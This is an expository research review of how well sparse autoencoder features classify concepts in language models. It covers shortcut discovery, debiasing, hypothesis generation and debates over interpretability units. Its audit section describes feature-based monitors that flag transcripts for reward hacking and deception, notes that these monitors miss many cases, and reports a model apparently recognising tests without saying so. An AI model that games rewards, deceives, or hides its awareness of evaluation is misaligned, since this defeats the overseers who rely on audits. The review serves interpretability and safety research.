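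Consider a hypothetical set of 10,000 headlines, of which 1,000 mention surprise. When tested against another headline for the same article, the surprise headlines win 60% of the time and the others win 50%. Suppose a feature fires on only 500 headlines, all of which mention surprise. It is a poor detector because it misses half of the headlines that mention surprise. But the headlines it fires on win 60% of the time and the rest win 50.5%, so the measured gap is 9.5 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 10.

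More generally, suppose that a concept raises the average outcome by Δ, and that the feature's mistakes have no connection with the outcome. The gap between texts on which the feature fires and all other texts is then

gap = Δ × [P(concept | fires) − P(concept | silent)]

The first probability is the feature's precision. The second is small for any rare concept, even when the feature misses many cases. In this example it is 500 out of 9,500, or about 5%.

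False alarms do more damage. If the feature also fired on 500 headlines that don't mention surprise, its precision would be 50% and the gap would shrink to 4.4 points. Peng and colleagues give an example from a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme. If the feature had fired on all animals, its early activity would have been much weaker evidence of planning.

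Once a feature used for discovery has led someone to the idea of surprise, a person or a language model can label every headline for surprise and test the connection directly. This test doesn't use the feature, so the feature's misses can't distort the result as they can in detection, where the feature's output is the final result.

The check catches false discoveries but can't recover missed ones. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, or if the feature fires too rarely to show a clear pattern, nobody will think to test that concept. Misses can also be systematic. If absorption stops a general "animals" feature from firing on dogs, the search could miss an effect that comes mainly from dogs, unless it also finds the dog feature.

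### Shortcuts in three datasets

Researchers have used features to look for spurious correlations in their own training data. They find the features that best separate the two classes, check what those features respond to, and look for any that respond to something irrelevant to the label.

Bricken and colleagues did this with their probes for prompts about biological weapons. One feature, which fired on instructions about academic formatting, had a large weight in the feature probe towards "harmless". It fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the probe had learned a real pattern in the data that was irrelevant to harm. Text that triggers the feature misled both the feature probe and the raw-activation probe, so the raw-activation probe had apparently learned the same shortcut. When the team retrained the feature probe without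 this feature, it did worse on several synthetic datasets but no worse on the human one, which is consistent with the shortcut coming from how the synthetic prompts were made.

Smith and colleagues took their harmful training prompts from one public dataset, HarmBench, and their harmless ones from another, Alpaca. One of the features that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set because the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers rewrote the data to remove this and other formatting differences, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone. They also note that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed, since this method examines only the data.

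The third case comes from a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They also saw that the last token was more often a full stop in AI text and more often a space in human text. If the feature simply switched on at a final full stop, an AUC of 0.82 would mean that the share of texts ending with one differed by 64 percentage points between the groups. A probe that reads only the last token is especially vulnerable to this kind of cue.

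Kantamneni and colleagues then showed they could have found the full stop without an SAE. They ran their ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens from a large text collection, and the tokens it responded to most strongly were punctuation.

This is good evidence against the claim that only features can expose such problems. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good at finding them, because the team already knew what to look for, and the full stop was probably the strongest cue in the data. A linear probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its top examples may reveal only the largest shortcut. Features can in principle reveal several shortcuts separately, and many public dictionaries already include descriptions of their features. A fairer test would be to plant several shortcuts of different strengths in a dataset and count how many each method finds.

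Marks thinks reading a probe's top examples is arguably an interpretability method too, so the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to a simpler technique. Marks also mentions that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an auditing game, an exercise in which people look for hidden problems in a model.

### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned discovery into a general procedure called HypotheSAEs. It takes a collection of texts, each with an outcome such as clicks or a star rating, and produces short statements about what predicts the outcome. It has three steps:

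1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and train a TopK SAE on these embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only the desired number of features, such as 20.
3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a chosen feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them.

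They repeat the third step several times for each feature. A second language model then uses each description to classify 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, and the description with the highest F1 becomes the hypothesis. Because the SAE works on embeddings of whole texts, they don't need to pool over tokens.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong between choosing a feature and describing it. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Then

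|S(concept) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / n

where m is the lower of precision and recall, and n is the lower of two shares: texts without the concept and texts on which the feature is silent. If a feature predicts the outcome and its description fits it closely, the described concept must predict the outcome too.

The limit allows for the worst case, in which the feature's mistakes are closely related to the outcome. For the surprise feature with 50% recall, the limit is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, but the actual difference is only about 0.005. The guarantee is therefore weak unless precision and recall are both high, though discovery often works without it.

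Movva and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. The headlines came from experiments that randomly showed each reader one of two versions. The procedure produced hypotheses such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock do better, that headlines containing a question to the reader do worse, and that Democrats more often criticise tax breaks for the wealthy.

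Of 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three alternative methods. The alternatives included topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, and prompting a language model directly. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, about three of the 60 would be expected to pass by chance. According to Peng and colleagues, human raters also found the HypotheSAEs hypotheses more helpful than those from the alternatives. On synthetic data where the right answers were known, HypotheSAEs beat the alternatives by at least 0.06 in F1.

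The procedure was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Those methods call a language model separately to check each text for each candidate concept, whereas one pass through an SAE gives the strengths of all its features. The procedure cost about as much as BERTopic, a standard topic model.

A significant hypothesis still describes only a correlation. Even when readers see headlines at random, a headline that mentions surprise may also be longer or vaguer than the alternative, and either difference could explain the clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this problem by changing the second step so that researchers can choose features while accounting for other variables they specify. This helps only with variables they have thought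 of and measured.

### Reading a collection of texts through its features

HypotheSAEs trains a new SAE for each collection. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead reuse an SAE that Goodfire had trained on chat data for Llama 3.3 70B. They run Llama on each text, take each feature's maximum activation over the text's tokens, and use the resulting 65,536 values as an embedding. Most of these values correspond to features that have descriptions. The texts can come from any person or model, because Llama only processes them.

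The researchers compare two collections of texts by calculating the share of texts in each on which a feature fires, then looking at the features with the largest differences. They first tested this method on known differences, using films of different genres and replies in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same idea and 0.5 for a related one. Scores averaged 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones.

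They then compared the replies of different chatbots. To reduce the effect of bad descriptions, they wrote new ones for the top 200 features. One language model summarised these descriptions into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked every reply against each hypothesis. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Using features revealed larger confirmed differences than two methods that used only language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. The saving is greatest when many models are compared, because the embeddings can be reused.

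Features can also reveal which properties tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts on which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share on which both fire. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always fire together, however rare they are. The team looks for pairs with a high score and very different descriptions, because a link between similar concepts such as "dog" and "pet" is unsurprising.

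In one test, researchers hid ten unusual texts, including Croatian text full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered these combinations. A language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the order.

The same method revealed an odd behavior in Tulu 3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the replies, because many answers to mathematical problems ended with "I hope it is correct". The instructions for generating that data included a request for this sentence. Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to add the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes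 for coding questions that had both. The comparable Llama model never did this. The language-model baseline had not found the correlation in the training data.

In one of their experiments, they used features to search for texts with a property that the user names, such as hedging. Although these are known concepts, the features generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that actually repeated itself. This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because the experiment didn't include a probe trained on labels for each property. It shows that features can be useful for detection when nobody has labels and the alternatives mostly respond to a text's topic.

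Jiang and colleagues note that absorption could also affect their methods, and that the SAE's training data limits which patterns it can find. The searches worked best on chat replies and similar text, which resembled the training data. The features also take more compute to produce than ordinary embeddings.

### Removing features by hand

A classifier that already depends on a shortcut still needs correcting after the shortcut is found. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes SHIFT, in which a person removes the unwanted features from a trained classifier. The method is meant for cases where no labelled data can separate the shortcut from the real property.

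They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then took these steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature in the model affects the classifier's loss, by approximating the change that would follow from setting the feature to zero.
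2. Read the texts that activate the most influential features, and the words those features promote.
3. Set to zero every feature that seems irrelevant to the profession.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The first step left 67 features, and the team judged 55 of them irrelevant, many because they had to do with gender. Before SHIFT, the classifier's answers matched a person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. Removing the 55 features reduced the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same accuracy on profession, so the human judgements were very good. Removing neurons chosen in the same way worked much less well.

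A later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy. Of the 55 features, ten came from the embedding layer, where the model has processed only individual words. Removing those ten helped the worst-served group more than removing the other 45. The post also describes an experiment that deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data, without using an SAE.

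| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removing only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Removing only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

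Deleting words did as well as SHIFT with retraining, but only with a probe on layer 1. With a probe on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words reached 86.5%. The difference matters little in practice because anyone could choose layer 1. The post criticizes the dataset, not the method, and suggests trying SHIFT on a task that no list of words captures, such as separating flattery from correctness.

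Deleting words works only if someone already suspects that the classifier relies on gender, whereas reading the influential features might reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Marks nonetheless thinks the impressive part of the experiment was removing a known shortcut without labels that isolate it. Word deletion doesn't need such labels either, and Marks accepts that its success weakens the case that SHIFT will work on harder problems. Another commenter doubts that the situation will arise often, because the effort put into interpretability could go into collecting better data instead.

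*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the easy task, repeating the Bias in Bios experiment with a faster way of choosing features that needs fewer of them than SHIFT. None of the paper's six baselines deletes the gendered words.

SHIFT depends on recall more than other forms of discovery do. If a gender feature doesn't fire on some biographies because another feature has absorbed the gender signal, removing the gender feature leaves the classifier biased on those biographies unless the reviewer also finds the other feature.

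### Features as flags in safety audits

AI companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports the company's first use in these tests of tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Anthropic used SAE features to flag training transcripts from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of that model's system card. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for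 worrying behaviour.

The summary gives no precision or recall for the features in this process. They can't be calculated from the percentile cut-off alone, because it only sets how many transcripts the system flags. If the percentile applies to whole transcripts, a feature will flag about 1,000 out of 100,000. If only 50 of the 100,000 contain the behaviour, at least 95% of the flags will be false alarms, however good the feature is. If 5,000 contain it, the feature will miss at least 80% of them.

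Filtering can remove false alarms, but it can't recover transcripts that the features missed. This does little harm if the aim is to find examples worth reading. It matters much more if someone takes a lack of flags as evidence that the model didn't deceive anyone, especially since the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested mostly didn't activate when models lied. Estimating how many transcripts the features miss would require checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or adding transcripts known to contain the behaviour and counting how many the features flag.

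Anthropic has also used a related tool, the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't rely on a fixed dictionary. The tool, described in the company's interpretability publication, Transformer Circuits Thread, consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but a fluent description can still be wrong, so auditors need other evidence to confirm it.

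## What classification results say about features as units of understanding

People who use features to find patterns or flag transcripts can manage with units that are only roughly right. Those who want to explain how a model works usually hope for more, namely that the features are the concepts the model itself uses. The evidence on precision and recall seems to count against this hope:

1. If features were the model's own concepts, they would classify inputs by those concepts reliably.
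2. Features often don't classify inputs reliably.
3. So features are not the model's own concepts.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the first premise is about the model's concepts, while most of the evidence for the second comes from human labels.

### Testing the premises

The argument from human labels to the model's concepts assumes that the model has the labelled concept. If the model has only a concept close to harmful intent, a perfect feature for that concept will still score badly against the harmful-intent labels. This assumption is safe in some experiments. The "starts with S" feature missed "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe found the letter in its activations. In synthetic data, researchers choose the true features, and most of the SAE designs Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few of them.

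A dictionary could contain the model's concepts and still classify inputs by them badly, because each feature has a decoder direction and a separate encoder rule for when it fires. Choi and colleagues showed that a nearly correct dictionary can come with inaccurate feature strengths.

When both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the features tested. The S feature's failure isn't evidence against the Arabic-script feature in another dictionary. It also doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of first letters, and the probe's success suggests that the model has one. Success proves even less than failure, because random directions and mere correlates can also match a label well. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's concepts.

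### Why DeepMind changed its priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a practical version of this argument. They accepted that an imperfect account of a model could be good enough for debugging it or detecting deception. But they reasoned that if SAEs were progressing toward such uses, they should already help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent, and linear probes did better, especially on unfamiliar prompts.

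They list four possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE could lose, which may be a basic problem with the method |
| It is a simple function of a few concepts, but the SAE learned them badly | Better training could help |
| Some of the directions needed are missing from the dictionary | Better training could help |
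| The dictionary represents spurious cues as well as the real signal | Removing the features for those cues could help |

Smith and colleagues guess that several of these are true at once. Harmful intent might also be a vague idea that depends on the labellers' values, but then it is surprising that linear probes generalised so well.

One of their results suggests that the SAE's dictionary missed information in the activations that helped classify unfamiliar prompts. On familiar test data, a probe on the SAE's full reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

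The team then gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar results across many datasets, and other groups had reported failures when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Most successes in comparisons with good baselines involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression. Smith and colleagues write that no single failure was strong evidence, but that it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for a real breakthrough.

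They planned to work instead on comparing different models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason before answering. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and investigating puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main flaws. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign.

### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

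In an exchange reposted under DeepMind's article, Marks says he thinks the probing experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. That idea could be false however good the SAE is, so even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probe.

Suppose a prompt counts as harmful when enough of 200 weak signs are present. A perfect dictionary would have a feature that detects each sign without error. A probe limited to five features could use only five of the signs, while a linear probe could add up all 200. The five-feature probe would therefore do badly at detecting harm, even though each feature classified its own concept perfectly.

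Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the article, replied that the team changed its mind because of several failures and known flaws such as absorption and low recall. The team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. Nanda still counts it against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent matters and a method that people justify by its usefulness should be good at it. He would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he takes the size of the gap to mean that the SAE didn't find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

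The first possibility would mean Marks is largely right. If harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, an SAE without a feature for it has missed nothing. But Nanda is probably right that these SAEs were flawed, because they lost information in reconstruction, which a perfect dictionary would not, and extra training on chat data considerably improved the best single feature.

They also disagree about what the failures are evidence against. Marks thinks that poor reconstruction and blurred features are evidence against SAEs in particular, but that a win by an ordinary baseline shows people need interpretability in general less than they thought. Marks counts a linear probe as such a baseline if people use it only to classify and never examine its direction. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which to keep, as SHIFT does.

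Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. Marks mostly agreed, and wrote that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. But Marks also wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already.

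### Detecting a concept and causing behaviour

A unit of explanation should also help explain what the model does, and classification can't test whether it does. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which affect its output in a way people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that choosing features by what activates them can miss the ones with the desired effect.

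A feature can be a good classifier without affecting the model's output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1, 1) for French text and (0, 0) for all other text, and later layers use only the first. A feature that reads the second number detects French perfectly, but setting that number to zero doesn't change the output.

A commenter on DeepMind's article reports a similar result from experiments in 2023. Linear probes classified well, but changing or removing their directions didn't control the model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels, gave directions that classified less well but worked well for interventions. Subtracting one class's average activation from the other's gave a direction that did well at both. The same distinction between classifying well and controlling the model applies to SAE features, though none of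 these directions were SAE features.

Hoang and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which poor classifiers have large effects. In one of their tasks, the prompt defines made-up pairings, such as "produce" and "smell" together meaning "find". It then lists several words, including one of the pairs, and the model has to answer with the matching label. Because the pairings are arbitrary, the model must look up the answer in the prompt.

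For this and three other tasks, the team collected 50,000 examples that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly. They looked for features that fired at the last token on at least 90% of the examples, regardless of wording, and set those features to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other features with similar firing rates and strengths. The table shows the results for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features.

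| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Made-up word labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules about made-up words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

These features play a large part in the model's computation, but knowing whether one of them fires is almost no help in predicting the answer. If a feature fires on at least 90% of a task's examples, and half of those examples have some property, the feature must fire on at least 80% of the examples with the property and at least 80% of those without it. Its AUC for that property therefore can't exceed 0.60 when firing is scored as 1 and not firing as 0. Such features might still be good detectors of the task itself. The selection rule guarantees high recall for the task, but it doesn't limit how often the features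 fire outside it.

The effects were smaller for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Removing its five copying features lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% in the control. A feature's importance therefore also depends on the dictionary it belongs to.

Hoang and colleagues call these features pointer-like, because they support an operation that can act on any words. They contrast them with value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in. To compare their effects, the team removed one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's scores for every possible next token:

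Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

The changes for each prompt form a vector, and the average cosine similarity between these vectors measures how consistent the effect is. The average is 1 if the feature always pushes the scores in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Few features had a single consistent effect. Removing a feature always changes the reconstruction along the same direction, but later layers respond to that change differently depending on the prompt. Pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects, while the effects of value-like features more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions.

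Controlling a concept may also take far more features than detecting it. To change which country the model associates with a city, without changing facts such as the city's language, an automatic search selected 2,828 features from the TopK SAE and 12,900, about a fifth of the dictionary, from the SAE with an L1 penalty.

### No canonical dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) rejects the view, which many researchers had hoped was true, that features are canonical units, meaning one set of basic concepts that any good SAE would find and that nobody could break down further. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) cites the paper for the finding that the features an SAE recovers can be split into simpler parts.

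Without canonical units, precision and recall describe a feature in a particular dictionary rather than a concept in the model. Bussmann and colleagues followed a feature for female words and names that covered "Lily" in a small SAE but not in a larger one, so its recall changed although the model was the same.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A search for the best feature for a label could therefore succeed in one SAE and fail in another trained identically except for those values.

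Two dictionaries that contain different features can't both be complete lists of the model's concepts, but each could be a correct partial list. If a model had a million concepts and each SAE found a random 100,000 of them, any two SAEs would share only about 10% of their features, even though every feature was genuine. Instability alone therefore doesn't show that features are wrong. Work from 2026 proposes several other units of understanding, which lead to different predictions about precision and recall.

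### Sets of features

If no single feature covers a concept, perhaps the whole set of active features does. Bolik and colleagues measure how similar two inputs are by the overlap between their sets A and B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If features 1, 2 and 3 are active on one word and 2, 3 and 4 on another, the words share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. On this view, a single feature can have low recall as long as enough of the set is active whenever the concept is present. Adding a compatible property should add features without removing any. In the paper's example, a yellow shovel should keep the features of a shovel and gain those for yellow.

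Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data, but SAEs for real language models didn't. Bolik and colleagues built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun. They counted how many of the features that fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it when adjectives were added. Typically 20% to 60% stopped, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

Some of these losses may be correct. In "this is a yellow shovel", "shovel" no longer directly follows "a", so a feature for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. Absorption could explain other losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed much the same pattern. Among the lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. A lower cut-off might therefore recover some of them, though with lower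 precision.

A group of features can still detect a concept more reliably than any one of its members. If three features for "shovel" each had an independent 40% chance of switching off, at least one would keep firing 94% of the time. But the group would also give a false alarm whenever any of the three did.

Sets of features didn't match human categories especially well either. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap in their features and compared the groups with categories from psychology studies. Feature overlap matched those categories no better than the model's raw activations did. It also had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical an example is, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers conclude that the sets have meaningful structure, but that this structure is the model's own and doesn't behave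 like a list of human properties.

### Curved manifolds

A model may represent continuous quantities such as years, colours and temperatures along a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of as separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that manifolds are likely to be the right unit of understanding. They found many in Llama 3.1 8B, including a loop for the days of the week. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards "Thursday" smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the shape affects behaviour.

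An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. It can use the same small group of features for every point and encode the point's position in how strongly each feature activates. Or it can tile the manifold, so that each feature covers only one part of it.

A feature can score poorly as a classifier because it is broader or narrower than the label. Suppose the seven days are equally common in a test set. A feature that fires on all of them detects "day of the week" perfectly, but its precision for "Wednesday" is 1/7. A feature that fires only on Wednesday has perfect precision for "day of the week", but its recall is 1/7. In both cases the F1 for the mismatched label is 0.25, although each feature detects its own part of the loop without error. The manifold account therefore predicts low recall when a single tile is compared with a broad label, and much better recall when people group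 the tiles correctly.

Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two arrangements in Llama, with considerable overlap between features and more features than were needed to represent the shape. Some year features fired on years ending in one particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

To find the groups without labels, they fitted a model of which features fire together:

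p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong negative values matter too, because features for neighbouring stretches of a curve may almost never fire together. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unexpected group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

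Manifolds might also explain why different training runs produce different features, since there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of earlier findings. They also warn that grouping features after training is unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

### Atomic features in larger dictionaries

Other researchers think the original hope was right and that SAEs have been too small or too sparse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the same assumption as SAEs, that a model represents an input as a sum of a few directions with different strengths:

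f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

At most K of the M strengths are above zero on any input. If the inputs are varied enough, this set of directions is provably unique in the sense that any other dictionary that describes the inputs exactly with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2K directions at once.

Their main theorem is directly about classification. It concerns a dictionary of m features that is close to the best possible for its size and lets K of them fire at once. Concept i, which is present in a share pᵢ of inputs, gets its own feature whenever

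pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of the shares of all concepts rarer than the m-th most common one. "Its own feature" means one whose F1, at a suitable cut-off, exceeds any chosen target below 1. The most common concepts should therefore have features with nearly perfect precision and recall, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones without losing the rest.

This guarantee is weak. If the share of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the theorem covers a number of concepts proportional to √m, and √m is only about 360 for a dictionary of size 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

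Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, which also depend on the training data.

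They also looked for general features that disappear and return as dictionaries grow. The table shows the recall of the best feature for words starting with "a" on four kinds of these words.

| Features in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by SAE size. A small SAE has room for just one general feature. A medium one does better by combining the general concept with each specific one, such as "a" with "ab", so no single feature covers every case of the general concept. A large SAE has room to represent the general and specific concepts separately. The dip disappeared when they let more features fire at once in the smaller SAEs, so the limit on active features may matter more than size.

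This is the same kind of failure as the "short" example, but the theory avoids it partly by assumption. Suppose a parent concept with direction a is always present when its child, with direction b, is present. For any λ, their sum can be rewritten as

z₁a + z₂b = (z₁ + λz₂)a + z₂(b − λa)

Absorption corresponds to λ = −1, which stops the parent feature from firing when the two strengths are equal. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be stronger than the parent, so a negative λ close to −1 would sometimes make the parent's strength negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. When λ is zero or above, both features fire on exactly the same inputs as before even though the directions can change, so the theory determines only what the features classify.

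Peng and colleagues' results conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that average recall falls as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues used embeddings of whole texts, let more features fire in their larger SAEs, and scored the best feature for each labelled concept. Tian and colleagues worked with tokens inside a language model and averaged over many features. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions inside language models.

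Stable features also needn't be the model's own concepts, since similar training methods could repeatedly find the same convenient directions. Curved shapes don't rule out atomic features either. Peng and colleagues show that a few features with correlated firing can produce the manifolds for dates and colours. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes might help show whether features are atomic or mainly tile curves. If they mainly tile curves, larger dictionaries should produce narrower tiles with lower recall for the broad concept. If there are atomic features, a detector of the broad concept should remain or reappear as the dictionary grows.

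### Atomic units as a standard

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use "atomic" differently. They don't claim that models contain a unique set of atoms. They ask what a dictionary must be like for people to explain a model with it, and they set five conditions:

- Each feature represents one concept.
- Each concept has only one feature.
- The dictionary covers all the concepts.
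- Every feature is used.
- Few features fire on any one input.

For a classifier, the first condition requires high precision. The next two together require high recall, because no other feature detects the examples this one misses.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and focused on dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation. A language model read a feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly the feature should fire on them. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, and it was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant features were also more often redundant, meaning another feature had nearly the same decoder direction.

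Redundant features can have high precision and low recall. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical dictionary with several features for colour, each of which fires only in a particular context. Every firing is correct, but each feature misses most mentions of colour, so someone who reads only one of them will think the model is tracking something narrower than it is.

Zhang and Wang found a real pair like this in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times, so they would count as detectors of different things in any classification test. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts, both made "aim" more likely as the next token. Their effects had a cosine similarity of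 0.94, so the two detectors acted as almost the same unit on those prompts.
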